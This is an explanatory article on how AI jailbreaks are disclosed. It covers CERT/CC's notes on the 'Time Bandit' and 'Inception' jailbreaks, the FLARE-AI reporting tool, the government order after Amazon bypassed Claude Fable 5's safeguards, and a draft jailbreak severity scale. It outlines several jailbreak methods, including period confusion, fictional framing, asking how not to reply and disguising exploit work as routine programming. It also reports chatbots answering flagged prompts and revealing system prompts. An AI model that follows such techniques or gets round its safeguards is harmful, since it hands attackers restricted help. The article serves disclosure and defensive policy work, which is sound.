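David Kuszmar found the "Time Bandit" jailbreak of ChatGPT in November 2024, according to SC Media. Over several turns, the attacker confuses ChatGPT about which historical period is under discussion and gradually moves towards forbidden subjects.

Kuszmar first tried to report the flaw to OpenAI but could not reach anyone there, according to a BleepingComputer article that Digitpatrox reposted. He got a referral to Bugcrowd, the outside platform that runs OpenAI's bug bounty, but thought it was too sensitive to file with a third party. He then contacted the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other government bodies, but got no help. He finally reported it through VINCE, CERT/CC's online case management system. CISA sponsors CERT/CC's vulnerability notes, so it was well placed to refer him there.

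Some finders go to a coordinator because they fear the vendor. If a vendor has retaliated against reporters or threatened to sue them, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests asking a coordinator to act as a neutral third party or pass on the report without the finder's name. Kuszmar instead had trouble getting anyone to take the report.

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) came out on 30 January, 45 days after CERT/CC notified OpenAI. CERT/CC had reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT removed the prompt, stated that it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. One safeguard had evidently flagged the prompt without stopping the reply. That part of the problem looks like an ordinary bug, since OpenAI could cancel the answer whenever a prompt is removed. Training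 the model itself to refuse such prompts would be harder.

One version of the attack worked without logging in, so OpenAI could not have stopped someone using it by closing an account.

CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, but gave little evidence for this. In the statement CERT/CC quoted, OpenAI thanked the finder and described its general safety efforts, but did not mention a specific change. CERT/CC reported no retest. Further down in the same note, CERT/CC lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and says it had received no statement from the company. That section may include only what vendors enter in VINCE themselves, which would explain the contradiction.

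### The April note on several companies' chatbots

Kuszmar also found one of the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which spells his name "Kuzsmar". His jailbreak, which he called "Inception", uses fictional framing. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which works by asking a chatbot how it should not reply. Both could get chatbots to produce content about drugs, weapons, phishing and malware. Nearly the same wording worked on different companies' chatbots, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness.

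CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, and low severity is one of its usual reasons for declining a report. But it also considers how widely a flaw applies and whether its involvement would help. A flaw shared by eight companies is a strong candidate for acceptance by both criteria.

It published the note on 25 April 2025 and revised it four days later.

| Company and chatbot | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days until publication | Jailbreaks that worked, according to the note | Status in the vendor list |
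|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | both | "Not Affected" for one, "Unknown" for the other |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 6 March | 50 | both | "Unknown" |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 6 March | 50 | both | "Unknown" |
| Google (Gemini) | 6 March | 50 | both | "Unknown" |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | both | "Unknown" |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 18 March | 38 | Inception only | "Unknown" |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | both | "Unknown" |
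| Microsoft (Copilot) | none given | none given | both | not in the list |

Five companies had slightly more than the usual 45 days' notice, but X had only 17 days. CERT/CC did not explain why it notified some companies later. It may have learned only later that the jailbreaks worked on Meta AI and Grok, or had trouble finding the right contact. It listed Grok under X, the social network, although a separate company, xAI, developed the chatbot.

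The note includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it did not name them, so a business choosing between these chatbots could not tell from the note which developers had made changes. Some companies may have replied outside VINCE, as OpenAI seems to have done in January, so "Unknown" does not mean that a company ignored the report. Nor does it mean that the company's chatbot was safe.

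### DeepSeek's distinction

DeepSeek answered on 27 March, three weeks after CERT/CC notified it. The report had apparently included an example in which the chatbot revealed its system prompt and "internal parameters". DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up and that no real information had leaked. It therefore considered the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

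If the leaked details had been real, DeepSeek would have had to investigate a breach, work out how the chatbot could reach confidential information, and redesign the system to prevent it. Companies using DeepSeek's models would also have had to check whether their own system prompts were exposed. If the details were invented, the remaining fault was in which requests the model had learned to refuse. DeepSeek could reduce that fault through training and classifiers, but the work would have no obvious end.

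DeepSeek's explanation is plausible, because language models invent system prompts when users press for them and have no ordinary way of reading their own trained parameters. But users also extract genuine system prompts. CERT/CC published neither the chatbot's version nor the real one, and only DeepSeek could compare the two.

Even if DeepSeek was right about the leak, its reply did not address CERT/CC's broader point that nearly the same words worked on many chatbots. All these products process the developer's instructions and the user's text together, so in an everyday sense part of the weakness comes from their architecture. But this is a general weakness of language models rather than a mistake specific to DeepSeek.

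The distinction also seems to have affected the public record. DeepSeek accepted that the report described a jailbreak, but its status for one of the two flaws is "Not Affected", which makes sense only if "affected" means having an architectural vulnerability. A customer who read only the status would conclude that the jailbreak did not work on DeepSeek, although the text above the status lists DeepSeek among the chatbots it worked on.

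### Where the coordinator's steps fit badly

A coordinator checks the report, then looks for every affected vendor, sets an embargo, collects the vendors' replies and publishes. CERT/CC followed this procedure for both notes, but several steps are designed for flaws that are either present in a product or absent from it.

Checking a jailbreak takes repeated attempts, but the April note contains no model versions, attempt counts or success rates. It is therefore unclear whether CERT/CC tested all eight chatbots or relied on the finders for some.

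CERT/CC also has no list of components to show which chatbots share a weakness. If a chatbot is missing from the April note, the jailbreaks may have failed on it, or nobody may have tried them. Many companies also build products on someone else's model, as Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's. When a vendor does not reply, CERT/CC tries, before publishing, to alert the "downstream" vendors that depend on it. With a chatbot, often only the developer that didn't reply knows who those customers are. Each customer may also have added its own system prompt and classifier, so a jailbreak of the underlying model may not work on the customer's product.

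CERT/CC can publish early when attackers are already using a flaw, but this exception is hard to apply to a hosted chatbot because most of the evidence is in the developer's private conversation logs. CERT/CC therefore depends on the developer to reveal misuse, even though doing so could bring the developer bad publicity sooner.

CERT/CC copies vendors' statements into its notes word for word and accepts them even after it publishes a note. A company can therefore put its disagreement on record, but if it only promises to improve its model, readers learn little about whether the jailbreak still works. The machine-readable version of the January note, which CERT/CC reissued in July 2026, supports only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected". Neither would describe the result well if a developer cut a jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 5%. The product list in that file is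 empty, so a security tool that relied on it would not connect the flaw with ChatGPT.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *FLARE-AI* that users of hosted models often cannot tell which version they are using, and that after the developer changes the service, nobody outside can reproduce the original problem. With ordinary software, a tester can compare the old version with the patched one.

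Confirming a fix would also take many attempts. A tester needs about 60 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that a jailbreak now succeeds less than 5% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. The April note covers 15 combinations of jailbreak and chatbot, so testing them all would take about 900 attempts, and that would cover only one wording of each jailbreak.

CERT/CC intends every eligible vulnerability it coordinates to receive a CVE ID, a number in a shared catalogue that security teams use to track known flaws. Both jailbreak notes have only CERT/CC's own reference numbers, so a company that tracks its exposure by CVE ID alone would miss them.

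### The 2025 proposal for reporting AI flaws

Also in 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by more than 30 AI researchers, proposed a flaw-reporting system designed for AI. Its lead author, Shayne Longpre of MIT, described the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. People who found a flaw either emailed the developer and heard nothing more, or posted it on social media to shame the company.

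The researchers wanted a standard report form, with rules for good-faith testing such as protecting privacy and not harming users. They also asked companies to offer good-faith testers safe harbour, and proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025).

Such a centre would accept reports of vulnerabilities, as CERT/CC does, but also of problems that involve no attacker, such as false answers or racial bias in medical imaging. This would avoid arguments like the one over DeepSeek's "architectural" vulnerability, because a finder would only have to show that the system behaved in a way it should not. But it would bring in far more reports, and someone would have to decide which deserved attention.

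### What a FLARE-AI report contains

Longpre and others then built FLARE-AI, an open-source website for writing and sending such reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced its release on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. FLARE-AI provides the report form and part of the sharing system from the 2025 proposal, but only the companies can promise the legal protection that the proposal also called for.

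Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the one run by MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. The team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the reporting options at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.

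A FLARE-AI report starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site stops the report and directs the user to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. A jailbreak found in testing would normally become a vulnerability report, since it could help an attacker but has not yet hurt anyone.

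The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The core of a report identifies the system and describes the flaw, its type and its likely effects. Finders can add steps for reproducing the flaw, evidence, statistics, a session number that helps the developer find the conversation in its logs, and their plans for publication. Developers also asked for the model version and whether the finder used a website, an API or another company's product. Those details would have helped with Mindgard's findings on Kimi, because it was unclear whether the weakness was in the model or in Moonshot's service.

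The statistics are optional, which keeps the form short but may leave the developer without a jailbreak's success rate. Throughout Longpre and colleagues' interviews, finders asked for fewer questions, while the people who receive reports asked for more detail.

The finder can download the report and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list. The software preselects developers, coordinators and databases based on the finder's answers. This saves the finder from filling in a dozen forms, which Zhu and colleagues estimate could take a day or more. But automatic routing to developers depends on which systems the finder names. If someone tests a jailbreak only on Claude and names only Claude, the software won't preselect Google, even if the jailbreak also works on Gemini.

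CERT/CC could fill that gap. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports go into VINCE, where CERT/CC's analysts and the university's AI security response team review them and contact the affected companies if they think this is justified. CERT/CC can then issue a note and a CVE ID. The university also presents FLARE-AI as a possible link to an AI cybersecurity clearing house that the US government has called for. But a faster form will not give CERT/CC more analysts, and CERT/CC already turns down some valid reports for lack of time. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's developers that near-identical reports could flood the system. Jailbreaks make this likely because a small change in wording can look like a new discovery.

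Sending one report to many recipients also increases the risk of a leak during the embargo. Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that would give developers the full technical details but limit incident databases to the public information. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy of reports by default, so an attacker has no single store to steal.

### Testing and developers' involvement

Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. In some sessions, security researchers used prototypes of the reporting form to report real flaws they had found earlier. They found ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, and the team fixed both. These sessions tested whether people could complete the form, and Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether developers would respond faster or fix more flaws.

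FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026. It could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Zhu and colleagues did not name those organisations or report any jailbreak that a developer had fixed through the system. They invited visitors to send a "first test report".

Developers helped to design FLARE-AI. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part in the consultations, and one of the paper's co-authors works at Google. Several of the organisations consulted had also committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI. The team did not consult the other four companies in CERT/CC's April note (DeepSeek, Mistral, Microsoft and X) or Moonshot. It acknowledges that it spoke mainly to North American and European organisations.

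Taking part in a consultation does not commit a company to answering reports or letting finders warn its competitors. Some bounty contracts forbid such warnings, although Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows them, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A finder bound by a contract that forbids warnings could fill in the FLARE-AI form but could not send it to everyone on the list.

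## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak report that led to a government order

The FBI and CISA did not help David Kuszmar when he took his ChatGPT jailbreak to them. By contrast, senior US officials received a report by Amazon's researchers in June 2026 on a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and about a day later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. It also switched off Mythos 5, the less restricted version it had given to selected partners.

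US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### The order of events

Anthropic has published its own chronology. The government had not published the order when lawyers analysed it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. However, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Most of what reporters learned about the phone calls came from anonymous sources. Fortune's fullest account of Amazon's part is Herrera and Nolan's *The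 week that changed AI* (2026). The times in the table come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | Anthropic |
| By 11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic about the bypass | Herrera and Nolan, who give no source |
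| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials, then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The order reaches Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios |
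| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | Anthropic |

### How the report reached the White House

Herrera and Nolan describe Jassy's warning as almost accidental. In their account, he mentioned his researchers' findings on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to tell Bessent. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked before the call. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

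A company that answers a government's question has less choice about what to report than one that volunteers a warning. Either way, Anthropic could have had at most about two days to respond before Jassy passed the finding on, since Fortune reported that Amazon tested the newly released model.

Other companies may also have influenced the decision. Sources told Axios that at least five more called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, but Axios did not name them or describe what they reported. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, later told members of Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. A call could still have prompted that evaluation, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. A White House official told Cai and Haslett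 that the administration had presented Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof".

The government already had a dispute with Anthropic over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials suspected that one of the organisations with access, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the order was partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. If these reports are right, Amazon's finding gave the government a reason to impose controls that some officials already wanted.

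### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's version on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware.

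In a statement that Friday, Anthropic called the finding narrow. The company said it had seen the technique reveal a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and said the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. It also complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the security concern.

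Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Two days earlier, a source close to the company had claimed only that Anthropic told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. An administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. That is true, because Anthropic had said at launch that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks.

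Both sides agree that Amodei defended the safeguards and did not take the model down voluntarily. They disagree about whether he also refused to repair it; a source close to Anthropic told Axios that he did not. This made little practical difference, because Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new classifier within the 90-minute deadline and could have met it only by suspending the model. One source familiar with the government's thinking said that pausing access would have prevented the order. The order arrived almost three hours after the deadline should have expired, so Anthropic seems to have had longer to pause access than the 90 minutes it was given.

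### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. She described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when openly asked to look for security problems, but cooperated when the researchers presented the task as ordinary programming. They still had to do several steps by hand to turn its output into test scripts.

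Anthropic later confirmed that the model had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Moussouris considers this the normal work of defenders, who find a flaw, repair it and check that the repair holds. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she agreed the bypass was easy but argued that the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

Moussouris is well qualified to make this judgement, but Anthropic chose her to make it. She wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The colleagues who signed an open letter with her against the export controls had not read it, so their signatures are evidence of how much they valued the model, but not of what Amazon had found.

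Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the one exploit. An attacker would therefore have gained little on these tasks by getting past Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic published neither the number of attempts nor the models' answers, and it had an obvious interest in the result. The tasks were also too easy to show how much the bypass could unlock, since strong and weak models can both complete easy tasks. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If the same bypass worked on code with a subtle, unknown flaw, Fable 5 might produce an answer that Haiku could not. Anthropic says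 the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its post does not describe a test on harder code.

This helps explain why the two sides talked past each other. Anthropic judged the bypass by the model's output. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, which suggests that the government was considering the capabilities the safeguards still blocked.

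### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on its safety margin, the harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block. As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and they become dangerous at 80, though a real classifier cannot measure danger so precisely. If the developer blocks only requests that score 80 or above, an attacker can get a dangerous request through by disguising it so that its score drops from 85 to 75.

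Now suppose the developer blocks every request that scores 50 or more. The same disguise breaks the safeguard, but it lets through only requests in the safety margin, which would have scored between 50 and 60 and are all harmless. The dangerous request scores 75 with the disguise, so it stays blocked. To get it through, the attacker would need a disguise that lowers its original score by more than 35 points.

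This protection also blocks innocent users' requests, because the classifier rejects every undisguised request between 50 and 80. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon cloud business that sells access to the model, warned in its technical documentation that refusal rates on Fable 5 were "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models. Anthropic accepted the same tradeoff in biology, where it expected to block many legitimate users' questions.

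The margin works well against disguises that make a request look slightly safer, but less well against one that makes dangerous requests look completely ordinary, because a request that scores 20 gets through either threshold. Amazon's researchers used roughly this kind of disguise when they presented security work as routine programming. Results from harder code could show whether the technique stopped working as the task became more dangerous, which is another reason to want them.

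Amazon's bypass may also have gone beyond the margin. Anthropic's diagram separates the margin from a more ambiguous group of requests that could help either attackers or defenders, such as finding security vulnerabilities. Writing an exploit is more sensitive still. Anthropic called the behaviour a "borderline case" and classified the jailbreak as minor, a grade that allows for some intrusion into the ambiguous group. That classification is defensible for simple, known flaws, but it depends on what the answers contained as well as the type of task.

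### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend. Talks reached an impasse on Tuesday 16 June, but by Thursday Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal, according to Herrera and Nolan. The deal would include a framework for judging when future jailbreaks posed a serious danger.

Anthropic says Amazon's technique gets past the new classifier in under 1% of cases, and that the model may then give information too vague to help an attacker. The company does not report how many cases it tried. Even if the classifier had blocked every attempt, Anthropic would have needed about 300 independent attempts to show with 95% confidence that it blocks the technique at least 99% of the time.

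It also doesn't say how many extra harmless requests it admits the classifier blocks. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the older Opus 4.8 model. That average includes people who use Fable to write letters or plan holidays, so it probably understates how often programmers ran into the classifiers. Without comparable figures for programmers before and after the change, nobody outside the company can tell how much the fix hindered them.

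Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying to would only make the model worse for defence. If blocking one technique counts as a fix, Anthropic's figure contradicts the first prediction, but the company's admission about harmless requests supports the second. The day after Fable 5 returned, Moussouris published a post arguing that the industry was still slowing down defenders.

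Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in the company's own tests. The classifier therefore does little to stop someone from finding the flaws in Amazon's report unless Opus refuses. It does help when someone applies the technique to a flaw that Fable could find and Opus could not. If Anthropic is right that the technique never gave access to such abilities, the classifier's main benefit was probably that it helped to end the order.

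Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. But CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic's account, without the test results or any criticism that may have accompanied them. Earlier in June, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. CAISI did publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any such ban was either temporary or incomplete.

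### Pliny the Liberator's separate claim

Shortly after the launch, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, apparently acting independently of Amazon, announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. He also published what he said was the model's system prompt. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported that Anthropic had not confirmed the prompt was authentic.

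Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious risks. The company also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. A classifier may have blocked a request and sent it to Opus 4.8, which would explain the answers that did not come from Fable 5, but SecurityWeek does not say so.

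Anthropic also said a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. The company is in a good position to check because it stores the conversations and knows which model wrote each reply. Outsiders have only Pliny's screenshots and the company's description of them, which are not enough to settle the question.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By that standard, Amazon's finding was not a jailbreak either. In its 30 June post, however, Anthropic counted even harmless intrusions into the safety margin as minor jailbreaks. Refusal training is also one of Fable's safeguards. If Pliny got the model to answer questions that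 Anthropic had trained it to refuse, he jailbroke it in the ordinary sense, though the answers may have contained nothing he couldn't have found in a library. Schneier (2026) took the broader view in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that users had got past the restriction within days.

### Reporting a jailbreak to a government

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can pressure a developer by setting a publication date. A government can order the developer to act, which could be valuable if a jailbreak was helping someone attack a power grid and the developer would not respond. Amazon's report shows how quickly a government can use that power and how little control a reporter has over its use. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models, but the order covered only Anthropic's.

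Export controls were a poor tool for fixing a jailbreak. As written, they barred foreign security staff from using the model but not American criminals. They led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers behind it were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

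The government also did not share its evidence. Anthropic could start work because it had a copy of a report that it believed the order was based on. Without a report from the finder, a developer would have had to guess which weakness to repair. Anyone who takes a jailbreak to a government should therefore also give the developer the full technical report, preferably first, as Amazon reportedly did.

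By Monday 15 June, Moussouris and Fortune had publicly described the technique, including the wording of the prompt. Both models were offline by then, so attackers could not immediately use it against them. If Anthropic had persuaded the government to leave Fable 5 running while the company trained a classifier, these descriptions would have exposed a working bypass.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, Nolan reported. Anthropic instead publicly promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks quickly, give them new safeguards to test and take part in a federal clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. But it made these promises after losing its best product for more than two weeks, and they depend on its own judgement of which jailbreaks are significant. Anthropic has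 also begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared severity scale and opened a programme on HackerOne for reports from outside researchers.

The case offers little guidance to an independent researcher. Kuszmar made no progress with the officials he approached, while the head of one of the world's largest companies reached the treasury secretary in a day. The government's response may have depended as much on the position of the person who reported the flaw, and on its existing dispute with Anthropic, as on the flaw's severity.

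### Amazon's conflicting interests

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. It also rents Anthropic computing power, resells Claude to its cloud customers and offers them competing models. On launch day, Amazon had advertised Fable 5 as having "strong safeguards". It had also been one of the first companies to receive Mythos for finding flaws in its own software.

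These roles make Amazon's motives hard to judge. The shutdown reduced the value of its investment and left it with one less product to sell. It also removed a rival to Amazon's own models, and the export controls did not affect the other models it sells, as AI Central's *Investor and Informant* points out. As a host, Amazon could suffer if criminals used Fable 5 from its servers. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to export controls, and Amazon's financial interests conflict too much to show that he wanted them.

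Amazon did have advantages in reporting a security flaw, including skilled testers, early access to Anthropic's models and a business relationship with the company. Mindgard had no such relationship when it sent Anthropic a report and received an appeals form in reply. As an investor, Amazon also had good reason to want serious flaws fixed before they damaged Anthropic. Its position made the warning more persuasive to officials, who may have assumed that a company would not harm its own investment without cause. Sacks called the finder a highly credible partner of both sides.

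The conflict of interest became more awkward when Amazon helped repair the flaw and then vouched for the result. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog wrote that Amazon's red team had worked with Anthropic on the new protections, that these protections further reduced the risk of misuse, and that AWS customers would regain access to Fable 5 the next day.

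Herzog also said the most important objective of the safeguards was to stop adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". Amazon's finding looks more serious by that standard than by Moussouris's, since she thinks the most valuable thing the model does for defenders is help them find and fix flaws. Other security experts could judge how deep the research in Amazon's test was if they had the report, but Amazon and Anthropic have shared it only with the government, their partners and Moussouris.

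## Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor, while the Commerce Department treated it as a national security risk. They had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. For nearly two decades, software security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws from 0 to 10. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, whose partners use Mythos for cyber defence.

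Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks because they are unlikely to eliminate them all. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. The proof does not show that the remaining jailbreaks are easy to find or would do much harm, so someone still has to assess both for each one.

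### How the draft scale works

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth measure what the jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability measure how soon it could lead to a real attack.

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | the attacker could do the same with existing tools | the output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
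| Breadth of capability gain | the technique works on a single vulnerability | the same technique works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | the attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | the technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

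The assessor measures capability gain against everything attackers already have, including other public AI models. A jailbreak scores high only if it helps experienced hackers as well as beginners. Unreliable output lowers the score because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the few good answers. Skill at prompting a model is scored under ease of weaponization, not capability gain.

The assessor then adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or "Informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before. If each level were five times as serious as the last, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

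Adding the scores makes sense on a logarithmic scale because it multiplies the quantities behind them. A jailbreak that is twice as broad and twice as easy to use then counts as about four times as dangerous. But a famous, effortless jailbreak could still get a high total even if it gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic therefore stops the scoring if capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

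The total sets a minimum severity level, which assessors can use their judgement to raise but not to lower. They might raise it because a single output is very dangerous, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others that have not been fixed. This matters for narrow techniques, because a jailbreak with a very large capability gain may still get a modest total if it works on only one target, takes great skill and is secret.

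*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a standard database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic also uses a real vulnerability, Log4Shell, to show how a rating depends on when it is made. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great many Java programs use to record their activity. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021.

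If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could have found the flaw. If someone jailbreaks a model to do the same thing today, the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, since every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

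A jailbreak that got a chatbot to find Log4Shell and nothing else would have scored zero for breadth even in 2021, when the flaw was new. Assessors could still have raised its severity level, because Anthropic gives a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that justifies doing so.

A fair test of capability gain must use flaws that the tester knows about but other tools miss, because finding a well-known flaw gives attackers nothing new.

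### Amazon's finding on the draft scale

The following reading of the draft rules is unofficial and is not a rating by Anthropic. It relies on Anthropic's account of what Amazon found.

Anthropic reported that less capable public models could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If so, the capability gain is zero, which ends the scoring and gives Amazon's finding a rating of CJS-0. The technique worked on several vulnerabilities and used simple prompts, so it would have scored above zero for breadth and probably for ease of weaponization, but neither score affects the rating. Techzine also considered the jailbreak minor at most, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

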